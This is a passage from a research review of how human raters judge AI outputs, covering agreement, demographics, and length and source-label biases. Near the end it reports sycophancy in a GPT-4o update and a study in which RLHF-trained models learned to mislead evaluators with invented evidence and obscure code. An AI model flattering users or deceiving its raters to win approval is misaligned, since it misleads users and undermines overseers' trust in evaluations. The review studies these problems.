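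Still, other raters have also agreed more on a text's form than on its meaning. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. Agreement (alpha) was 0.61 for similarity of form but 0.33 for meaning. People judging which value a text expresses must also interpret its meaning, often including what the author left unstated.

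### Why some raters reach 0.90

The studies differ in their texts, questions and raters.

| Texts | Question | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replies from three steering methods | Does the reply show the target value? | Three people briefed at a university | Kappa 0.90 |
| Russian texts that two models labeled alike | Which of 10 values is most prominent? | Twelve people with a guide | Kappa 0.58 |
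| Short arguments | Yes or no on each of 54 values | Vetted US crowdworkers | Alpha 0.49 |
| X posts | Score from 0 to 6 on each of 19 values | 1,079 Americans with brief training | Rank correlation 0.20 |
| Comments on energy policy | Which of 54 values are present? | Five people | Kappa 0.01 |

The rows of the table differ in many ways, and none of these studies varied one feature while holding the others fixed. The table therefore can't show which difference matters most, and most of what follows is inference.

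Some of the gap between 0.90 and 0.20 comes from the measures rather than the raters. Jin and colleagues' kappa compares answers to one question across 300 replies, while Epstein and colleagues' correlation compares 19 scores within a single post. Two people could agree completely on which posts are about nature and still get a low correlation if they ordered the minor values in each post differently.

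**The texts** are probably the largest factor in how much raters agree. When steering a model toward a value works, its reply takes one side, and when it fails, the reply often just lists pros and cons, so raters see mostly clear yeses and noes. Nobody steered the X posts toward a single value. The Russian study suggests that clear texts aren't enough for high agreement, though its raters also had the harder task of choosing among ten values.

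The number of values is the factor with the most direct evidence. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed 141 people two 20-post versions of their own X feed. One was in X's usual order. In the other, the researchers had moved posts to the top if GPT-4o labeled them as expressing a particular value. Participants saw the value's name and definition and picked the feed they thought contained more of it. They chose the re-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Applying kappa's correction for chance gives (0.761 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.52.

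Even when people have only one value to look for and 20 posts to find it in, they often disagree with GPT-4o's label. Some of those disagreements will be GPT-4o's mistakes. Results varied widely by value, from 100% for preservation of nature to 47% for interpersonal conformity (not upsetting or harming other people), though each value had only about 30 answers on average. Nature again seems unusually easy to recognize.

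In a second experiment, 250 people could adjust many values at once. They became worse at recognizing the re-ranked feed as they combined more values, although the decline leveled off. Recognizing a mixture of values isn't quite the same as answering 19 questions about one post, but the result supports the idea that one value is easier to judge than many.

**Yes/no questions** can raise or lower agreement compared with rating scales. If one rater would give a post 2 for caring and another would give it 5, both may answer yes and so agree. But on a borderline text, raters who would have given it 1 and 2 may give opposite answers. The yes/no format should therefore raise agreement most when texts are clear, as Jin and colleagues' mostly were. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same texts and values in both formats.

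A shared briefing may also have helped Jin and colleagues' three raters agree. Epstein and colleagues' study doesn't show how much training helps, because the qualifying check was easy to pass and there was no untrained group for comparison. A simple experiment could separate the effect of the texts from that of the raters by having a few hundred strangers rate Jin and colleagues' 300 replies and three briefed students rate the X posts. If the strangers also reached about 0.90, the clarity of the texts would explain the high agreement.

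### Asking the same rater twice

People also sometimes label the same text differently when they judge it again later, which limits how far they can agree with anyone else. A systematic review of language research in *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that papers rarely report this kind of consistency.

In one of the larger tests, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the cases came back twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual choice in about 6% to 20% of their answers on average, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favored the same patient, and less consistent when some details favored each patient.

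Choosing a patient is a different task from saying which value a text expresses, so these rates may not carry over. But they do show how quickly small inconsistencies reduce agreement. Suppose two raters have the same view of every text, and that view is "yes" for half the texts. If each rater gives the opposite answer at random 20% of the time, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of texts, for a kappa of only 0.36. If each does so 6% of the time, kappa is 0.77.

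On the same assumptions, the agreement among Jin and colleagues' raters implies that each made mistakes on less than 3% of the replies. Such consistency would be remarkable on hard cases, so it also suggests that most of the replies were easy to judge.

For numerical scores, the usual rule is that the correlation between two raters can't exceed

√(r₁ × r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are each rater's correlation with their own earlier scores. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) shows how this rule can fail. Annotators scored texts for how subjective they were, and two of them later scored 250 of the texts again. Their new scores had correlations of 0.58 and 0.42 with their own old ones, so the rule gives a ceiling of 0.49. But in the second round their correlation with each other was 0.68.

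The rule assumes that raters' errors are random and unrelated, but these two annotators seem to have changed their standards in the same direction, perhaps because they understood the task better by then. In the first round, no correlation between annotators on these texts was stronger than 0.24. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the 250 texts included some on which the first scores were more than 50 points apart. Gaps that large tend to shrink on a second try even if nobody has learned anything.

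A person can also be consistent about one part of a judgment and not another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled what each segment did in the story, then repeated the task months later. The reader divided the myths in much the same places both times but gave the segments different labels. One reader and three myths are very little evidence, but the result resembles what happens when someone sees both times that a reply favors the old ways but labels the value tradition the first time and conformity the second.

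Other raters are consistent with themselves but still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters saw some pairs of responses again after a long delay, in reverse order, and their ratings never changed by more than one point. This is a weak test of consistency, because two different people will often be within one point of each other on a five-point scale. Still, the repeat ratings suggest that forgetfulness and inattention weren't the main reason agreement between raters on meaning was so low (an alpha of 0.33).

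*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) tests more directly whether disagreement is a stable trait. People rated emotional scenarios on 17 dimensions, and the researchers measured how each person's ratings differed from those of others who rated the same scenario. When they split each person's ratings in half, people who differed from others in one half tended to differ in the same way in the other. These differences had a correlation of 0.66 between the two halves, compared with about zero when the researchers shuffled the raters' identities.

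Epstein and colleagues tested whether a model could predict how a particular person would rate the values in a new post. GPT-4o without extra training had an average correlation of 0.165 with individual raters, below the 0.201 between two people. After further training on the 600 posts with the highest consensus from a sample of 1,000, it reached 0.294. Adding each person's answers to 25 calibration questions about other posts raised this to 0.334. Some of the disagreement was therefore personal and predictable, but the gain from the calibration questions was small. The remaining disagreement could be inconsistency, or individual ways of reading that 25 questions are too few to capture.

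## Raters' backgrounds and whose judgment gets averaged

People may judge a text differently depending on their age, religion or politics, so the pooled label may depend partly on whom the researchers recruited. Suppose a chatbot jokes about a religious custom, and 70% of people in group A would call the joke acceptable, compared with 30% in group B. Everyone else in both groups would call it harmful. The table shows what researchers can expect from 100 raters.

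| Raters from A | Raters from B | Expected votes for "acceptable" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 58 | Acceptable |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | Tie |
| 30 | 70 | 42 | Harmful |

The joke and both groups' opinions are the same in every row. Only the recruitment differs.

Adding raters in the same proportions makes the label more repeatable, but it still depends on the mix of raters. If researchers draw three raters at random from a pool that is 70% group A, the majority will call the joke acceptable 62% of the time. With 101 raters, it will do so about 95% of the time.

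Researchers who recorded only the votes could also easily mistake the difference between the groups for ordinary disagreement. Two raters from the same group agree 58% of the time, and two from different groups agree 42% of the time.

### What diverse samples disagree about

Few studies collect enough ratings per text to look for such groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) is an exception. It reports ratings from 123 Americans who each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single yes made the rating "unsafe". After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, 104 ratings per conversation remained. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe" and 33% were "unsafe".

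The raters' majority label differed from a safety expert's label on 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. Careless clicking is unlikely to explain the gap, because each conversation had about 100 raters. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied a stricter standard or known of risks that other people missed.

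Among the ethnic groups, Latine raters agreed with one another most by a standard reliability measure, but White raters agreed most by the share of people who chose the most popular answer.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023 and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The ranking of the models changed with the raters' region. One model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those from Asia.

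Some of that movement is probably chance, since random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. Participants also chose their own topics, so a regional difference could come from what people asked. But Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed when people with different backgrounds asked nearly identical opening questions. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists.

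They then tested what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew small samples from their US participants, took the model each sample rated highest, and checked how well it suited the others. Samples of 10 chose a poor model more often than samples of 100. Models chosen by 100 men tended to be worse for everyone else. Compared with models chosen by 100 people of all backgrounds, those chosen by 100 White participants seemed slightly better for the US sample as a whole but were worse for non-White participants.

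*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited them to be nationally representative of each country. Participants chose among four replies to everyday requests. The researchers picked three of the replies to span a difference in values, such as traditional religion versus secular reason, with one reply at each end and one in the middle. Preferences varied widely within all five countries, so a person's country is a poor guide to which reply they will prefer.

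The same study shows that raters can disagree only about the texts they see. When 21 models wrote their own replies in English, the replies leaned secular and individualistic, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. If someone tells a chatbot about a death in the family and all four candidate replies are secular, raters who would have preferred a mention of faith cannot show it, and the data will overstate agreement. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies included a traditional one. Asking a single model for four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%.

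Zhang and colleagues used that method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, whereas only one person did so for each prompt in PRISM. Researchers can therefore use the newer dataset to see directly how people differ over the same replies.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) found that age made the largest difference to which models people preferred. The researchers, who work for the crowdwork platform Prolific, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chat with two models at once and choose between them. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over.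 In the same age groups in Britain, it came second and tenth.

Changes in rank can exaggerate differences of opinion, because many of the lower-ranked models had almost the same score. Participants were also judging which model they preferred, and 65% of their comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Ordinary conversations may rarely raise the issues on which groups would disagree most.

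### Comparing the public with written rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public judgments with the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of at least five prompts. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably differ. The participants didn't read the rules. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same replies according to the rules, and the researchers compared its rankings with the participants' rankings.

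People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used some of the disagreements to revise the rules. It rejected or postponed other changes after an internal review, which also considered risks that participants hadn't been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political manipulation.

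The 80% measures agreement with one model's reading of the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading, which could make the rules look closer to public opinion than they are.

An average of 80% could also include a group that disagrees with the rules much more often. If four fifths of participants agreed with the model 87.5% of the time and the rest only 50% of the time, the average would still be 80%. Guessing between two replies would also produce 50% agreement. OpenAI left disagreement among participants for later research and based its proposed changes on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback methods the company is investing in.

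### Noise or information?

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement among raters as noise. They assume that each text has a correct label, that raters sometimes miss it, and that pooling answers gets closer to it. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice of collecting three to five answers per item and combining them before releasing the data. Pooling works well when a question has a definite answer, like the meaning of "president" in Snow and colleagues' test. It also produces the single answer developers need when a system must either send a reply or block it.

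Perspectivism is the view that raters' disagreement can be information about the raters themselves. Epstein and colleagues argue that it suits judgments of values. One of their examples is a post pointing out that not all disabilities are visible. Raters agreed that the post strongly expressed concern for all people and didn't express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some took it as a reminder to be humble when judging strangers and others saw little humility in it, so a middling average score would describe neither reading.

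Some evidence suggests that keeping raters' disagreement is useful in training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained models on people's toxicity ratings. Using every rating reduced toxic output about 53% more than using the majority vote. However, there were about three times as many ratings as texts, so the benefit may come partly from having more training data.

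Perspectivism can excuse bad data, since someone who clicks at random also produces an unusual set of ratings. Aroyo and colleagues looked for signs of poor work, including very fast answers and the same label on every conversation. Speed is good evidence of inattention, but a rater who sincerely thought all 350 conversations were safe would give the same labels as one who always clicked the same button. The researchers concede that they need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from error and poor task design.

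Researchers can test whether raters disagree because they have different perspectives or because of noise, such as carelessness or unclear instructions. They could give a random half of the raters a fuller definition, then have everyone rate a second batch of texts a few weeks later. If a rater is stricter than others on both batches, carelessness is an unlikely cause. If the raters with the fuller definition agree with each other much more than the others do, the original instructions were probably unclear.

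The evidence so far suggests that disagreement can come from stable differences between raters or from unclear instructions. Raters' differences were fairly stable in *Too Categorical to be Human*, whereas a clearer instruction might have settled the disagreement over the X post about a solar storm.

Better instructions can also hide a real difference of opinion. If researchers tell raters that any joke about religion counts as harmful, raters from different backgrounds will agree on the label without having changed their minds. Such a rule is reasonable when raters are identifying which Schwartz value a text expresses, because the definition is supposed to settle what counts, but it defeats the purpose when researchers want to know whether people approve of the text. Kirk and colleagues wanted people's own preferences, so they gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good.

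### How much do demographics explain?

Age, gender and ethnicity often explain little of the disagreement among raters. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in whether people labeled them sexist, with demographics and unexplained variance making up the other 8%. Raters with only a high school education had 37% lower odds of calling a tweet sexist, while gender and age had no significant effect.

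In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analyzed four datasets of offensive and hateful language. Their statistical model accounted for some texts being harsher than others and some raters being stricter than others. In the two datasets they analyzed in full, no trait of the raters had a clear effect by itself. An earlier analysis of one of those two datasets had found demographic effects, but it didn't account for each rater's general strictness. Each person in that dataset rated about 50 comments, so if a few older raters happened to be strict, an analysis that ignored who gave which rating would treat hundreds of harsh scores as separate evidence about older people.

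Combinations of traits mattered more than single traits. In one dataset, older conservatives tended to give lower hate-speech ratings and older liberals higher ones, so an average for older people would have hidden the difference. In the other dataset, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'.

Such patterns don't always reappear with new raters. Maurer and colleagues randomly split 4,309 raters from many countries into two halves and ran the same analysis on each. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. Their method discards small and uncertain effects, so some that appeared in only one half may be real but weak. The only trait with an effect by itself in both halves was an attitude, how much a person cared about protecting others from harm. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) had earlier linked ratings of hate speech to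 personality as well as age.

Studies that try to predict ratings disagree about the value of demographics. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, including the ratings in DICES. Including a rater's age, gender, race and education in the input improved the model's predictions somewhat. Identifying the individual rater improved them much more, and adding demographics to that identification helped little. Demographics were almost useless for predicting the ratings of people who were not in the training data. The earlier gains had come mainly from raters with a unique combination of traits, which let the model distinguish them as individuals.

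In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), by contrast, demographics improved predictions of individual ratings by 10%. Survey answers did the same, and using both gave a 22% improvement. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the choice of dataset and model may explain such conflicting results.

Statistically significant differences between groups can also be modest. Ali and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender. They report that men found the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. Given the type of model they used, these percentages probably refer to the odds of giving a higher rating. In that case, if half of women's toxicity ratings were above some point on the scale, about 45% of men's would be. Agreement within each group was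 low (alpha between 0.33 and 0.44), so people disagreed a great deal with others of the same gender, ethnicity or politics.

Raters' group membership can determine a text's label even when it explains only a small share of the variance in votes. In the joke example with equal numbers from each group, it explains only 16% of the variance, but the two groups have opposite majorities. Differences between groups may also be concentrated in a few texts. Maurer and colleagues found signs that women react more strongly than men to slurs about prostitution, a difference that would barely show in an average over thousands of comments.

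All of this evidence concerns approval or perceived harm. It is less clear how much background affects judgments of which value a text expresses, although raters in Epstein and colleagues' study were more likely to see some values if they held those values themselves.

### Quotas, weights, separate results and individual predictions

Researchers who expect groups of raters to differ can use quota sampling, which means setting a number of places for each group and recruiting until they are full. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. Equal numbers make groups easier to compare, but they also give small population groups as much weight as large ones in an overall average. To estimate what the public thinks, researchers need quotas that match each group's share of the population.

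Quotas are hard to fill. Nearly half of the final 104 raters in DICES belonged to the youngest of three age groups. When Epstein and colleagues recruited people to supply social media posts, they couldn't fill 17 of the 109 places for people aged 55 and over, so they took more posts from the older people they did recruit.

If the mix is wrong, researchers can reweight the ratings afterwards:

p = Σ w_g p_g

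Here p_g is the share of raters in group g who gave a certain answer, and w_g is that group's share of the population. Suppose group A makes up 40% of the population but 70 of the joke's 100 raters. The unweighted share for "acceptable" is 58%, but the weighted share is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46%, which reverses the label.

Reweighting makes the result less precise, because 30 people have to represent 60% of the population. The estimate is only about as precise as one from 70 raters recruited in the right proportions. Reweighting also assumes that the people recruited from a group resemble the rest of that group.

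Petrova and colleagues reweighted their results to match census data by adding together separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. This method would miss cases where the effect of age depends on politics, as it does among older conservatives and older liberals.

Even with quotas or weights, researchers have to report each group's results separately to show that groups disagree. For example, 70% of group A might find a joke acceptable, compared with 30% of group B. But dividing raters by several traits at once soon makes the groups too small. Three age groups, four ethnic groups and two genders make 24 combinations, so a study with 104 raters would have an average of about four people in each. Comparing more groups also makes researchers more likely to find a difference by chance.

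Predicting each rater's judgments, as Epstein and colleagues did, avoids treating everyone in a group as alike. It requires earlier ratings from the same people, so researchers have to keep an identifier for each rater, which Pandita and colleagues note is often missing. The approach suits a product that adapts to its user but is less helpful when everyone gets the same reply, because someone still has to decide whose predicted judgment counts.

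### What a volunteer sample can support

Almost everyone in these studies chose to take part, even if they were paid. Petrova and colleagues criticize Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models and vote, because its voters are self-selected and anonymous. When Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to Chatbot Arena's data, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly better than they had with Kirk and colleagues' own participants. But Chatbot Arena's users ask more about programming, so the difference may come from the questions as well as the people.

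Prolific's members also chose to join. A 70-year-old who does online tasks for money is probably more comfortable with technology than most 70-year-olds, and an age quota doesn't correct for that.

Volunteers can still show that a reaction exists. If 30 of 40 volunteers find a reply insulting, a developer has good reason to look at it again, whatever the rest of the public thinks. Volunteers can also compare steering methods when the difference is large and unlikely to depend on background. Jin and colleagues' raters said yes to about twice as many outputs from ConVA as from the plain prompt. Other readers would have to see the texts very differently to reverse that order.

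Only three people, all recruited at a university, rated ConVA's outputs. Their ratings can't show how often the outputs would convey the intended value to the general public, or whether older readers or readers in another country would see different values in the same replies.

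## Errors that raters share

Raters who all make the same mistake agree with each other, so a high kappa doesn't rule the mistake out. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 crowdworkers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. Measured against labels from more careful raters, a single worker was right 75.1% of the time. If workers made their mistakes independently, the majority vote of five would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority, from an average of five or six ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time.

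Errors in the reference labels may explain some of the shortfall, but workers evidently often misjudged the same sentences. When most people would misjudge a sentence, adding raters makes a wrong majority vote more likely.

### Length, formatting and a confident tone

In 2023, *Style Over Substance* tested raters with planted errors. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, grammar and factual accuracy. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The 377 crowdworkers compared the versions in pairs. Their choices determined each version's Elo rating, a chess-style score in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

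The crowdworkers rated answers of about 100 words with several major factual errors at 1025, and correct answers of about 50 words at 970. By those ratings, they would prefer the long wrong answer to the short correct one about 58% of the time. Twenty people with master's degrees reversed that order, rating the long wrong answers at 892 and the short correct ones at 1029. But even they rated long answers with one minor error (1137) above short correct ones.

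A confident tone also makes errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up, then marked factual errors in the texts, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

| Tone of the text | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
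|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts, while the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. The researchers' figures are rough, because they checked only about 60 texts of each kind and knew what they were testing. But only a large bias could turn 2% into 25%.

Similar workers looked like good raters in an earlier experiment by Hosking and colleagues. When one of two replies was an answer to a different request, they rated it lower more than 97% of the time. Their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1. But they also marked the misplaced replies as false and self-contradictory more often, although putting a reply under the wrong request doesn't make it false. They seem to have decided that the reply was bad and then found faults to match. Fabbri and colleagues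 suspected something similar of the people who scored summaries.

The preference for length has persisted as models have improved. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model. Visitors at a conference and online then asked questions, read answers from two unnamed models and voted. Of the 999 votes that picked a winner between answers of unequal length, 72% went to the longer one. The longer answer won 57% of votes when the two were nearly the same length and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks, so inattention doesn't explain the preference.

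Some of that preference is probably sensible, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. Huang and colleagues think people wanted complete, detailed answers. Votes on ordinary answers don't show whether raters like detail or are biased toward length. *Style Over Substance* helps separate the two by comparing a short, correct answer with a long one that contains planted errors.

### Expectations and source labels

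People's opinions of a model also depend on what they have heard about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six GPT or Claude models. Each person first read a page describing a model from the same family. A third read about the model they would use, a third about a better one and a third about a worse one. They then used their model to recreate an image, draft a message applying for a sales job and make up funny acronyms.

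Before starting, people who had read a description of a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read about a worse one. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The description had no clear effect on the quality of people's work, which depended on the model they actually used.

Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in each person's opinion of the model. The quality of the work had a standardized slope (0 means no relation) of −0.01 for opinions of the model's usefulness and 0.11 for opinions of its intelligence. Whether the model had met expectations had slopes of 0.47 and 0.50, respectively.

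The paper's title slightly overstates these results. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and its scores correlated only about 0.30 with human scores, so the study could easily have missed a link between quality and opinion. Participants also rated a model after a whole session with it, and raters who score single texts may rely less on reputation. But the experiment shows that a description can change ratings of the same model, which is reason enough not to tell raters which outputs came from the new method.

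Labels that name a text's source can have a large effect too. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected 16,200 judgments from Mechanical Turk workers on pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI. Workers guessing without labels correctly identified the human text about 50% of the time for rephrased paragraphs and persuasive writing, and 57% for news summaries. Other workers saw either correct or swapped labels. The table shows how often they preferred the text a person had actually written.

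| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarizing | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuading | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

In every task, most workers chose whichever text was labeled "Human Generated". A majority vote would therefore usually have selected the text with that label, and the result would have looked like a finding about the writing.

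*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) found a smaller effect when 556 people chose which of two passages better matched a literary style. They picked the AI's passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when they were swapped, a shift of 13.7 points. The human label named Raymond Queneau, a celebrated French author, so some of the shift may be due to his name.

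Not every study finds that authorship labels affect ratings. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers gave short stories an average of 4.72 when the label named a human author, 4.52 when it named an AI and 4.37 when there was no label, but these differences could be due to chance. With roughly 85 readers per label, the study could have missed a modest effect. It also didn't ask readers to choose between a "human" text and an "AI" text side by side, a task that probably makes people think harder about the label. The effect may also depend on what readers are rating. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an effect on perceived accuracy but little else.

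### Approval of answers that agree with the user

People tend to like answers that take their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how sycophancy, a model's excessive agreement with users or flattery of them, affected 1,604 people. About half read about a dispute in which an online community had judged one person to be in the wrong, and imagined being that person. The others discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both experiments, some people got replies that endorsed their behavior and others got replies that didn't.

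People rated the endorsing replies about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They also became more certain that they had been right. Their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship was 28% lower in the imagined disputes and 10% lower in the real ones. A developer who looked only at the quality ratings would choose the model that made people less willing to repair the relationship.

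In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

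Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. Four days after the rollout began, the company started restoring the previous version. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

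OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so users' approval conflicted with the company's stated values, and the model's behavior followed the approval. Users hadn't necessarily judged badly, because a thumbs-up records whether someone liked a reply, and many of them did. OpenAI's error was to treat those ratings as evidence that the model was behaving as intended. The account is limited evidence because it comes from the company itself, gives no figures for how much users preferred the update, and doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up reward from that of the other changes.

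### Training on approval

A model trained to win approval can learn which mistakes people fail to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method that rewards a model for writing replies that people are likely to approve of.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

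The model barely became more accurate, but people's approval rate for its output rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The table shows how often they accepted output that was wrong.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Human ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests, as raters' own checks did | 29.6% | 47.9% |

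When training the model raised the rate at which raters accepted wrong answers from 41% to 65%, it also meant that adding raters to a majority vote would increase errors instead of reducing them. Suppose every wrong answer has the same chance of convincing each rater. Before training, a majority of three raters would accept a wrong answer 37% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters only 3% of the time. After training, those figures would be 72% for three raters and 99.9% for 101.

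The raters tried at least as hard with the trained model. They used their full three minutes on the questions, spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the model had become better at inventing evidence, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Its programs were harder to read and passed the raters' tests more often. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the resulting model misled people far less, so the flawed reward was probably the cause.

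These were small models doing two tasks, and the size of the effect could be quite different for larger ones. Huang and colleagues' results from October 2026 are more mixed. They gave each agent the votes on its own model and three more days of training. Eight of the ten models moved closer in the ratings to a reference assistant made by NVIDIA, even after an adjustment for style. The model that gained most had increased its median answer from 61 tokens to 508. But another cut its answers from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed near the top, so writing more wasn't the only way to please people. Gains in human ratings were not clearly related to gains on standard tests of ability.

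### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Planted errors** let researchers measure how often raters catch a known fault. They are a harder test than attention checks, which Hosking and colleagues' workers would have passed. To test fluency judgments, researchers could double a word or scramble a sentence in some replies and count how many of these faults raters notice. They could also plant faults in long and short replies, or in confident and hesitant ones, to see whether style affects how often raters catch them.

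Hiding source labels from raters is well supported. Without labels, workers in Zhu and colleagues' study were close to evenly split between human and AI text. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding which model people are rating, or at least measuring what they expect of it. But blinding can't remove biases that come from the text itself. Voters in Huang and colleagues' study still favored longer answers when they didn't know which models they were comparing.

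**Length control** adjusts for style after the votes are in. Huang and colleagues estimate each model's rating r from

Pr(A beats B) = σ(ln 10 × (r_A − r_B) + γ·z), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Here z is the set of differences between the two answers in length, headers, list items and bold text, and γ gives the weight of each difference, estimated from the same votes. If two models are equally good and one answer is longer by one standard deviation, the longer answer has a 54% chance of winning with the length weight from the first round of voting and a 60% chance with the weight from the second.

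The adjustment removed the lead that NVIDIA's assistant held over the best agent-trained model, changing their scores from 1,182 and 1,161 to 1,094 and 1,095. It also reduced the spread among the ten agents' models from 365 points to 208. However, the formula doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may lower the score of a model whose answers are longer because they contain more information. The weights were also unstable, since bold text helped an answer in the first round but made no difference in the second.

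Asking about style and substance separately is easy, but it doesn't always work. *Style Over Substance* asked judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. When GPT-4 gave a single verdict, it ranked long answers with several minor factual errors above short correct ones. On the separate accuracy question, it put the short answers first, with an Elo rating of 1158 to 993. Crowdworkers still preferred the long answers on accuracy, by 1036 to 963. A separate question can't help raters who haven't checked the facts. It can also influence the overall verdict. When Hosking and colleagues had people look for specific errors first, those errors counted for more in their overall scores. Using different people for the two tasks avoids this.

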